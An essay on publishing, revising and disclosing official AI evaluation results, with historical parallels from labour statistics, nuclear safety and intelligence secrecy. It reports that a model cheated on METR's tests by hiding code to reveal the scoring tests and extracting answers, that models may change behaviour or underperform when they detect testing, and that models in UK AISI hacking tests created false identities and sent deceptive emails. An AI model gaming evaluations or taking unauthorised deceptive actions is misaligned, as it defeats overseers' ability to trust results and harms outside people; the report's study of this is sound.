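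Both groups also have interests that an opponent could point to. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, with money from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. This became widely known only around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. Marsh may add that Epoch AI's largest recent gift came from Coefficient Giving, a funder concerned about AI risk. Argentina's opposition published an average of several private estimates. An AI series would be harder to dismiss if it did the same and included at least one contributor whom sceptics of regulation support.

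Independent testers would also need legal protection. Developers' terms of service often restrict attempts to bypass safeguards, and a company can close the account of a researcher who tries. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which developers would promise not to ban or sue people who tested their models in good faith. A law could make that promise binding and stop a government from penalising anyone for publishing a rival score.

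Such a series should start before anyone suspects the official figures. Cavallo could accuse Argentina's statisticians because he knew how closely his indexes normally followed official ones in other countries. If UK AISI and an outside group scored the same released models for several years, they would learn how far apart their results usually are. If the gap then suddenly widened after a minister replaced the institute's director, Reed and Marsh would both have good reason to ask why.

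## Stating uncertainty and correcting mistakes

A gap between an official score and an independent one is suspicious only if it is wider than the gaps that honest methods produce, which can be very wide. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three different estimates of its time horizon from the same data. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

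| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR detected cheating by the model more often than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

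METR normally counts cheating as failure, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can solve the task. But the model might have succeeded without cheating, so this may underestimate its ability. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for such a capable model. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

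If Reed quoted 270 hours and Marsh quoted 11, both would be quoting METR's estimates. The 95% range for the 11-hour estimate, 5 to 40 hours, would not settle their argument, since it excludes both of the other estimates. It covers the uncertainty that remained after METR decided how to treat cheating, but not the decision.

### What a confidence interval covers

Suppose an institute gives a model 50 hacking tasks and the model completes 30, a score of 60%. Another 50 tasks of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score. Statisticians call this sampling error and measure it with the standard error:

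√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here 13.6 points, so it runs from about 46% to 74%. If the institute repeated the exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true success rate on tasks of that kind.

The institute would need four times as many tasks to halve the width of the interval. If it tested next year's model on 50 different tasks, the score would have to change by about 19 points before anyone could be confident that the models differed. A 6-point change from 60% would therefore be too small for Reed to claim progress or Marsh to claim a decline. Giving both models the same tasks would help, because the institute could then compare them task by task.

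In February 2026 CAISI and another part of NIST published AI 800-3, which gives guidance on these statistics. NIST's *New Report* explains its main distinction, between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. A model that always gave the same answers would have a benchmark accuracy of exactly 60%, with no sampling error, but it might do much better or worse on new questions. An official report should state which of the two it is estimating. Legislators will usually want generalized accuracy, because criminals will also use models for tasks outside the institute's 50.

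The distinction matters when evaluators repeat tasks, as UK AISI does. Suppose the 50 attempts were really five tasks, each run ten times, and the model always completed three of them and never the other two. The score would still be 60%, but the institute would have learned about only five tasks. For three successes in five tasks, a formula suited to small samples gives a range of about 23% to 88%. A report therefore needs to give the number of tasks as well as attempts.

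AI 800-3 also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, a method related to item response theory. It separates the variation between questions from a model's inconsistency on the same question. Using results from 22 models on three tests, NIST found that the method often gave narrower uncertainty intervals, though it requires more assumptions, which evaluators should disclose. The method also estimates how hard each question was for the models. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, these estimates had little relation to the question writers' own difficulty ratings. UK AISI should therefore check its own labels, such as "apprentice-level", against people's actual performance.

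Many evaluators do not calculate even a simple interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that almost no tools for small AI evaluations quantify uncertainty, and that many use a language model to mark the answers. The model makes marking mistakes, and an interval calculated from its raw marks does not account for them.

### What the interval leaves out

**Faulty questions.** Epoch AI's maths test, FrontierMath, had expert reviewers from the start. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In a later analysis, it assumed an error rate of 10%, which it considered conservative. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

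Sampling error on a test of that size is only about five points in each direction, so a reader who saw only the interval would have thought the scores quite precise. But the interval does not account for errors in the answer key. If a third of the official answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would score about 67%, and adding more questions of the same quality would not correct the score.

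An official report should state who checked the questions, how many they checked and what they found. It can also show how much the remaining doubts could change the result. If five of the 50 hacking tasks might be faulty, the true number of successes could be anywhere from 25 to 35, or 50% to 70%, before allowing for sampling error.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none".

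OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9%, which the model reached with an adapter. It scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. Both scores are legitimate. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, and the adapter shows what a customer can get from this one. The 99.9% then spread alongside the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had made this comparison itself. On the Standard harness, the score rose eightfold, rather than nearly thirteenfold.

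The older model would have gained from the adapter's features too. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how that model improved when OpenAI retained its reasoning and turned on compression. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels. A measuring body should do the same, and should also run an older model on each new harness it adopts. It needs to keep one harness to measure a trend, but it needs the best harness it can find to estimate the danger from a model, because attackers will also look for the best one.

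**Models that recognise a test.** METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may change its behaviour when it finds signs of a test. It might behave better than usual or deliberately do badly. If the developer lets evaluators read the model's reasoning, they can count the runs in which it mentions being tested. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how often that happens. Evaluators can therefore only report the count and state that it may miss some cases.

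An official entry that covered all this would still be short. For the invented hacking test it might read:

> The model completed 30 of 50 tasks (60%), with one attempt at each. The 95% range for similar tasks is 46% to 74%. We counted three cheating attempts as failures; counting them as successes gives 66%. With the developer's harness, the model completed 38 tasks (76%). Outside reviewers checked every task and found no faults. In four runs, the model mentioned being tested; without those runs, it scores 59%.

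### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Officials often worry that people will stop believing a figure if they hear how uncertain it is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 5,780 people in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure with a statement that it was uncertain and might be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance.

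The later online experiments varied the size of the range, the wording and the topic. One asked a national sample about migration, on which British opinion is divided. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty in much the same way as everyone else. Across the four experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for a verbal warning. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the number. Adding the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

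On 15 October 2019 the BBC showed readers one of three versions of an article about unemployment. The versions gave the rate as 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The 1,531 readers who answered a short survey considered the figure less certain when they saw the range, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. These readers already had a high opinion of the statisticians, so people who suspect the government of lying might react differently.

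The main results have held up elsewhere. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid pandemic. They told participants that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Some participants also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others saw a verbal warning that the number was uncertain. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the verbal warning lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal warning reduced trust in the source. In a second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, some participants read a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range from 371 to 1,081. Numerical ranges, even this wide one, caused no significant loss of trust.

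The evidence is mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite another Covid study in which giving a range for predicted deaths reduced trust in scientists. Neither team found that admitting uncertainty made people trust a figure more. A measuring body should therefore publish ranges because they are accurate and have little downside, not to win trust.

A bigger problem for AI is that readers may not notice how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an employment figure, people thought the figure was about equally uncertain. Readers might take METR's range of 13 to 11,400 hours for an ordinary margin of error, when it means the model might handle anything from two days' work to more than five years' worth. An institute with a result like that should describe it in working time and leave it out of the headline.

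### The Reactor Safety Study

A stated range can be far too narrow. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. His team traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core and combined the probabilities of the steps. The study estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary stated that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill a thousand people, roughly once in a million years.

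The team did give error ranges, and thought its accident probabilities might be up to five times too high or too low. But the summary's comparison with meteorites counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out the later cancers that the full report estimated.

After pressure from Congressman Morris Udall, the commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and should be used more widely. It couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure the error ranges were much too narrow. There was little data on rare failures, and the study team had struggled to estimate how often a single cause, such as a fire, would disable several safety systems at once. The group also found that the study's summary described the full study poorly. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its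 support for the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable.

That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after coolant escaped through a stuck valve and the operators misread what was happening. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and the Lewis group had urged the commission to make more use of such findings. Supporters and critics of nuclear power had spent years arguing about the comparison with meteorites rather than about these findings.

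An AI institute that estimates the chance of a catastrophe will, like Rasmussen, have to combine many uncertain steps, and it will have even less data than he had. It can publish such an estimate if a government needs one, but it should keep the estimate separate from its test scores, so that people don't lose trust in the scores if the estimate is discredited. Someone who did not write the report should check the summary against the full text, because most politicians will read only the summary.

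### Why revised job figures look rigged

Even a careful estimate may need changing. Every month the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 120,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they employ. It publishes a first estimate before all of them have answered, then revises it in each of the next two months as late answers arrive. It also recalculates its adjustments for seasonal patterns, such as Christmas hiring. Once a year it corrects the total using unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly every job and include new businesses that the survey missed.

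Newspapers report the monthly change in jobs, which is a small difference between two very large totals. The revisions of 1 August 2025, which led President Trump to dismiss the bureau's commissioner, removed 258,000 jobs from a total of about 159.5 million, or 0.16%. But they cut the growth reported for May and June combined by 89%, from 291,000 jobs to 33,000, so a slight error in the total looked like a large one to anyone who remembered the earlier headlines.

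The bureau's technical notes give a 90% range, counting only sampling error, of roughly 130,000 jobs in either direction for a monthly change. The first estimate for June, 147,000, was therefore consistent with almost no growth. Few readers knew this, because the headlines gave only the estimate. If they had seen the range every month, the revised June figure of 14,000 would have shocked them less.

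Revisions also tend to go in the same direction for several months when the economy turns, because the bureau has to assume that some recent patterns will continue. A run of downward revisions can look deliberate. That August, the bureau attributed the revisions to late responses and new seasonal adjustments but did not state how much each had contributed, so people who suspected fraud could supply their own explanation.

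### Revising an AI score

Readers are less likely to suspect a revision announced before anyone knows whom it will help. A month before correcting FrontierMath, Epoch AI posted a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that corrected scores would follow after human review. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* still includes the notice. An official institute could set regular dates for changes of method, as the jobs bureau does for its yearly correction, and announce serious mistakes as soon as it finds them.

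An institute that corrects its scores should keep the old ones public. Epoch AI keeps a link to the first version of FrontierMath, and METR keeps the original estimates from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* online with the code and raw data. If an institute replaced its old scores without keeping them available, an opponent who had saved a copy could claim to have exposed the change.

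The institute should also explain each change. When METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, it reported adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. OpenAI did worse with its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, in which five results changed after publication, according to a Fortune finding relayed by TNW. The model's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back again, while a rival model's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points. Every change may have an innocent reason, but readers learned of them from a reporter who had compared archived copies. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, suggested requiring developers to explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

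AI scores can be harder to revise than job figures. The bureau can add late survey answers to an earlier month's figures, but an institute can't rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn. If the only error was in the answer key, the institute can mark the model's old answers again, provided it kept them. This is a good reason to follow the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's advice to keep full logs, along with the model version, code and settings.

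If the institute has rewritten the questions, it can't reuse the old answers, so it should publish scores on both versions for every model it can still run, as CAISI could have done when it changed its tests. If a model scored 55% on the old version and 62% on the new one, Reed could not claim the seven-point difference as progress in AI, and Marsh would have no reason to think the institute had invented it.

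## Deciding what to publish and when

An accurate figure with a realistic uncertainty range can still mislead people if a politician chooses when to release it. A minister can hold back an unfavorable figure until after an election, or announce a favorable one before statisticians have explained its weaknesses. American rules against both practices arose partly from a dispute between President Nixon and the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

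### Nixon and the unemployment briefings

At the start of 1971, experts from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics explained each month's unemployment figures to reporters at a press briefing. In February they announced that the rate had fallen from 6.2% to 6.0%. Labor Secretary James Hodgson said this was of great significance. Harold Goldstein, the career official who led the briefings, called it marginally significant. A month later the rate fell again, to 5.8%. Hodgson found this heartening, but Goldstein called the picture mixed because employment and working hours had also fallen.

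Hodgson ended the briefings that month. He said professional staff shouldn't have to face questions about policy, but this explanation was less convincing because Goldstein had just contradicted him twice. Senator William Proxmire, the Democrat who chaired Congress's Joint Economic Committee, began calling the bureau's officials to explain the figures at public hearings instead.

In July the unemployment rate seemed to drop sharply, to 5.6%, and the bureau warned that its seasonal adjustment had probably exaggerated the fall. Nixon was furious and suspected a conspiracy of Jewish officials. His aide Frederic Malek counted 13 people he took to be Jewish among 35 senior staff. By August the rate was back above 6%, as the bureau's warning had implied, but a reorganisation that autumn still took Goldstein off the unemployment figures.

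The government's budget office tightened its rules on statistical releases in the years that followed, and in 1985 it set them out in Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, which still covers the main economic indicators. Agencies have to announce their release dates before the year begins, so nobody can quietly delay bad figures. The statisticians issue the figures themselves. The president can see them early through his economic advisers, but other officials get very little notice. Nobody in the executive branch may comment publicly for a period after the release, originally an hour, so reporters can read the figures before hearing how officials interpret them.

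The rules work only if people follow them. On 1 June 2018, 69 minutes before the US jobs report came out, President Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to seeing it. He had already heard the numbers, which were good, and bond traders guessed this from the tweet. Britain's Office for National Statistics has taken a simpler approach since July 2017 by not showing ministers its figures before publication.

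An AI institute can't copy the monthly calendar, because developers release models whenever they are ready. It could instead promise a headline result within 30 days of a model's public release and update its regular series on fixed dates. Developers would need to see a draft first, so more people would see the results early than with a jobs report. The institute should publish a list of those people. Ministers could wait an hour before commenting, like everyone else in government. That wouldn't have stopped Howard Lutnick from boasting about the Kimi K3 result, but it would have given reporters time to find the institutes' caveats.

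### What Washington published in 2026

No such rules cover AI scores in the United States, where officials spent much of 2026 withdrawing information. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement page was gone by 11 May and that its address later led to CAISI's site. The department gave no explanation. In June a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times attributed the deletion to White House officials who were still working on an executive order. The deletion left readers unsure whether the agreements still stood, though it kept nothing secret because the press had already covered them.

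Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, directs the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a test of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models", and developers can then volunteer those models for government review for up to 30 days before release. The order makes both the test and the threshold secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role in checking the work.

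About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out the order. CAISI could still test models for the government. According to the newspaper's anonymous sources, some officials took the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Some also thought the order assigned work that CAISI was already doing to a new group.

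July is a better date than June for CAISI's last public assessments. Transformer dates the end of the reports to June, but that is when officials gave the instruction to stop. CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but quotes the developer's market value on 17 July, so the final version can't have appeared before then. The joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI also came out in July, and Lutnick himself publicised it. The halt therefore either allowed exceptions for Chinese models or took several weeks to enforce. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and the center had stopped publishing its research by 8 November, when ABC News carried the Associated Press's account. The government has never publicly announced or explained the halt.

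The White House also planned not to publish the rules for the new reviews. On 3 August it said it had finished the framework, the document that tells developers how to take part. The order had not made this document secret, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that observers expected to read it. An official replied that just because things were unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials went through the framework with selected companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody else would get a copy.

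People on opposite sides of the argument about regulation objected to the framework being kept private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics from both sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules for developers, compared the framework to a rulebook that only the companies can read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

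By September, companies were confused as well. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said the definition of a covered model amounted to telling developers they would know one when they made it. That month, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework's text was still unpublished.

In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the government's AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The group sued on 1 September to get the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Later that month the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been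 partly revealed*.

On 30 October the government refused to release the rest. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter, which lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, all withheld in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

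Most of the 30 records are emails telling developers which "trusted partners" may use a model early. The government says it drew those names from companies' confidential customer lists, which is a fair reason to withhold them. Its reason for withholding the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, is harder to understand. The government cites an exemption that covers only classified information, although the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or classified only parts of it, but according to the letter they could not release even a part.

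As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the refusal, and the framework still appears to be unpublished. The new Democratic majorities can subpoena it from January, though the White House could resist in court for months. Meanwhile, people who want a recent official figure for an American model have had to rely on UK AISI, which has published hacking results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The case for secrecy

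Secrecy can prevent harm. If a test shows that a model can break into a common type of hospital equipment, it also reveals a fault that criminals could use before the maker repairs it. Leaving out the details may not be enough. In July 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky announced a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. He planned to withhold the details for a month while companies installed the repair, but another researcher guessed them correctly within two weeks, largely because he knew from the announcement that there was a flaw to find.

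Publishing results can also reveal how a government tests. Hickok criticizes the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A developer could use the same information to train a model to pass the tests. Developers also lend unreleased models voluntarily and may stop if an institute publishes too freely, which would leave the government knowing less as well.

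Harmless facts can become dangerous when combined. The Pentagon used this argument when the head of its weapons-testing office, Amy Henninger, removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view on 30 July 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes the department's warning that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. Adversaries could combine a long series of AI scores in the same way. For example, fifty hacking scores could show which kinds of attack American defenders have not prepared for, even though a single score reveals little.

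The Pentagon's decision also shows that this argument can be applied too broadly. The older reports had been public for years, so any competent foreign intelligence service probably has copies. The people most likely to lose access are American journalists, taxpayers and outside experts, who used the reports to learn which weapons didn't work. The testing office has also shrunk from 126 staff to 30, and outsiders will now find it harder to tell whether the office is finding fewer faults. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that laws from 1983 and 2011 require the reports to be public. After the September 2001 attacks, officials briefly took them offline but still gave printed copies to news organisations.

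In AI, the argument for secrecy is strongest for working attacks, unfixed flaws and test questions still in use, and much weaker for overall scores. The GLM-5.2 assessment, which CAISI published after the June instruction, gives hacking scores for three American models with some safeguards switched off, so whoever approved it evidently didn't consider those scores too dangerous to publish. On a public test of attacks on browser software, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

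### A finding that nobody can quote

During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap", meaning a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. President Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs that gave him good reason to doubt it, though they covered only part of the Soviet Union. He kept them secret because publishing them would have shown the Soviets what American cameras could photograph. His vice-president, Richard Nixon, therefore couldn't use the government's best evidence in his campaign against Kennedy. By September 1961, satellites had photographed more of the country, and American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers.

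A secret finding could not settle a public argument, though Eisenhower may have been right to protect the photographs. The same would be true if the NSA's director decided that a new model had crossed the hacking threshold. If Reed had a security clearance, she could read the result but not quote it. Marsh could reply that the threshold might be set anywhere, and she couldn't correct him without breaking the law. If both had clearances, they might agree in private, but their voters could not know why.

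Keeping findings secret also gives an advantage to whoever can declassify them. In October 2002 the US government published a paper on Iraq's weapons, based on a classified intelligence estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public version had dropped many of the estimate's qualifications and dissenting views. Voters saw a much more confident judgement than the analysts had made. An official who can release one sentence of a secret AI assessment could mislead people in the same way, even if the sentence is quoted accurately.

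### Three tiers of disclosure

An institute can divide each evaluation into three tiers and set a different publication rule for each.

| Tier | What it contains | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | The model and version, the score and its range | Everyone | On a date fixed by rule |
| Method | Number and type of tasks, harness, time and cost, safeguards on or off, known faults in the test | Everyone, unless the institute publishes a reason for holding something back | With the headline |
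| Hazardous detail | Working attacks, unrepaired flaws, live questions | The developer, people who can repair the flaws, and reviewers with security clearance | After repair or retirement of the test, if it is then safe |

UK AISI's tests on Zero Energy, its simulated company network, fit these tiers fairly well. In the headline result, two recent OpenAI models succeeded where an older one had failed. A criminal could learn from this which company's models to try, but could learn much the same from developers' own reports.

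The method tier gives both sides details they can cite. Marsh can point to the misconfigured router, and Reed to the limited budget. Neither needs the exact steps a model took to get from having no login to controlling the administrator's account. Those steps belong in the third tier, because someone could try them on a real network.

The decision to publish the cost figure is harder to judge. Knowing that GPT-6 Astra's successes typically cost $429 each would help a gang decide whether an attack was worth trying, but it would also help a hospital decide how much to spend on defence. The institute was probably right to publish the figure, because a gang with access to a capable model can find it out by experiment and a hospital can't.

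Sometimes even the headline is hazardous, as Kaminsky's announcement was. The institute should then delay it until a fixed deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI institute could set a similar limit and announce any extension. To avoid a repeat of the Iraq paper, the people who ran the test should write the headline, and a reviewer with security clearance should confirm that it matches the full result.

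The tiers can also cover accidents. Nolan reports that UK AISI disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that two models took against real people and organisations during hacking tests in July 2026, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute admitted that it had given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. Readers could understand what had gone wrong without seeing the text of the emails. UK AISI gave critics a good argument against its own precautions by publishing the number and the causes, which makes its less embarrassing reports easier to believe.

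### Missing reports

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has no unemployment rate for October 2025. Interviewers couldn't carry out the household survey because a budget dispute had shut down the federal government, and the bureau announced that it would not publish a figure. The gap is inconvenient for economists, but its cause is publicly known.

Nobody outside the government knows why CAISI's assessments stopped. They may have revealed too much to attackers or embarrassed a developer, or Cairncross may have wanted control of them. Reed will probably assume the missing results are frightening, while Marsh may assume they are dull and that security officials would rather people didn't find out. Missing results therefore add to the disagreement that the record is supposed to reduce.

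People without strong views may make the opposite mistake and draw no conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, describes an experiment in which one participant saw a number and chose whether to reveal it to another, who then guessed what it was. The first earned more when the guess was high, and the second when it was accurate. Participants mostly hid low numbers, but the guessers still guessed too high when they saw nothing. A government that publishes only welcome results can therefore expect some readers to give it too much credit.

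An institute can prevent both mistakes with a short notice. It might state that it tested a model in May and is withholding the result because of an unrepaired flaw. It might also state who made that decision and when it will review the decision. If the model is still a commercial secret, the institute can leave out the model's name until the developer releases it. The White House could have done this for CAISI in June by announcing how long the pause would last and which reports it covered.

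Explaining each gap also protects the whole record, because a set of true reports can give a false picture if someone chooses which ones to publish. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed this for antidepressants in 2008. Drug companies had registered 74 trials with the agency, which judged about half of them positive. Most of the unfavourable trials were either missing from the journals or published with a favourable interpretation, so a doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded. Turner could correct the picture because the agency had a list of all the trials, including the unpublished ones.

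The same thing can happen with an estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones. Suppose an institute tests eight Chinese models and finds lags of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 months, an average of 6. If it publishes only the four longest, readers will calculate an average of 8.5 months, even though all four reports are accurate. If it also lists the four tests whose results it didn't publish, a careful reader who assumes that every lag is between zero and 12 months can work out that the average for all eight is between 4.25 and 10.25 months. That range is wide, but it includes the true average and shows readers how much the missing reports matter.

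CAISI has also evaluated unreleased models, according to Edwards, but its best-known reports of 2026 cover three Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The reason may be innocent, since anyone can download these models and CAISI needs no developer's permission to discuss them. But choosing reports this way can bias the public record as much as choosing them for political reasons. Readers learn a great deal about the weaknesses of Chinese models, and learn about American models mainly as the standard that the Chinese ones fail to reach. CAISI could correct much of this bias without revealing secret scores by publishing a numbered list of all its evaluations, with the date of each, the developer's country and the reason for withholding any result.

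## Using an agreed figure to settle a dispute

People who need a figure may refuse to use it even when a public body publishes it on time, with its method and margin of error. American trade unions rejected the official measure of living costs during the Second World War, but in 1948 one of the largest unions agreed to tie its members' pay partly to the same measure.

### The cost-of-living dispute of the 1940s

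In July 1942 the National War Labor Board, which controlled American wages, had to rule on pay at four steel companies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' cost-of-living index had risen by about 15% between January 1941 and May 1942, so the board limited general wage rises since January 1941 to 15%. That October it extended this limit, the "Little Steel formula", to all industries. Lehman (1949) wrote in *The Consumers' Price Index*, a memorandum for Congress, that the formula brought the index into great prominence.

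Prices kept rising, but the limit did not change. By June 1943 the index was 24% above its January 1941 level. Unions had been collecting shop prices themselves, and some reported much larger increases than the bureau did. *Isador Lubin*, a chapter of Goldberg and Moye's history of the bureau, describes a substantial difference between the two sets of figures in Detroit. Bureau staff explained how to collect comparable prices, and when the union repeated its survey that way, the difference almost disappeared.

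A committee of the American Statistical Association, under the economist Frederick Mills, reported in October 1943 that the index was trustworthy within its limits. It thought many complaints arose because people used the index for purposes it did not suit. Union leaders still protested at the White House, and Time magazine wrote that President Roosevelt had seldom seen them so angry with him. At Roosevelt's suggestion, the board set up another committee under its chairman, William Davis, with two members from industry and two from the unions. The union members were George Meany of the American Federation of Labor (AFL) and R. J. Thomas, president of the United Automobile Workers.

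In January 1944 Meany and Thomas issued their own report, in which they calculated that living costs had risen by at least 43.5% between January 1941 and December 1943, while the index showed 23.5%. They argued that families were paying more to meet the same needs because the quality of goods had fallen and cheap lines had vanished from the shops. They also said the index left out restaurant meals, rented rooms and the cost of moving to another city for war work. Green (1944), a socialist writer who took their side, reports that they put the increase for food alone at 74.2%, against the bureau's 40.2%. Davis quickly pointed out that the report was not his committee's.

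He then asked three outside experts, led by Wesley Mitchell of the National Bureau of Economic Research and including the economists Simon Kuznets and Margaret Reid, to examine the index. In June 1944 they reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had done "a competent job, under very difficult market conditions". They estimated that the index understated the rise by 3 to 4 percentage points, mainly because the quality of goods had declined. The unions had therefore been right that the index was too low, but this error explained at most a fifth of the 20-point gap.

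The table shows what each estimate meant for a worker whose pay had risen by exactly the permitted 15%.

| Estimate | Rise in prices, January 1941 to December 1943 | Change in what the worker's pay could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 23.5% | −7% |
| Mitchell's committee | 26.5% to 27.5% | −9% to −10% |
| Meany and Thomas | 43.5% | −20% |

Even the bureau's figure supported the unions' complaint that the formula had cut real pay. The unions could have accepted it and argued about whether workers should bear that loss in wartime, but they spent much of 1944 attacking the bureau instead. Meany told the bureau's annual conference with union researchers that the bureau had "obsequiously acquiesced" in a policy of holding the index down to freeze wages. Frances Perkins, the labor secretary, ended the conferences. When the bureau added a note to its monthly release explaining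 what the index left out, the AFL's magazine announced that the bureau had admitted its figures were faulty.

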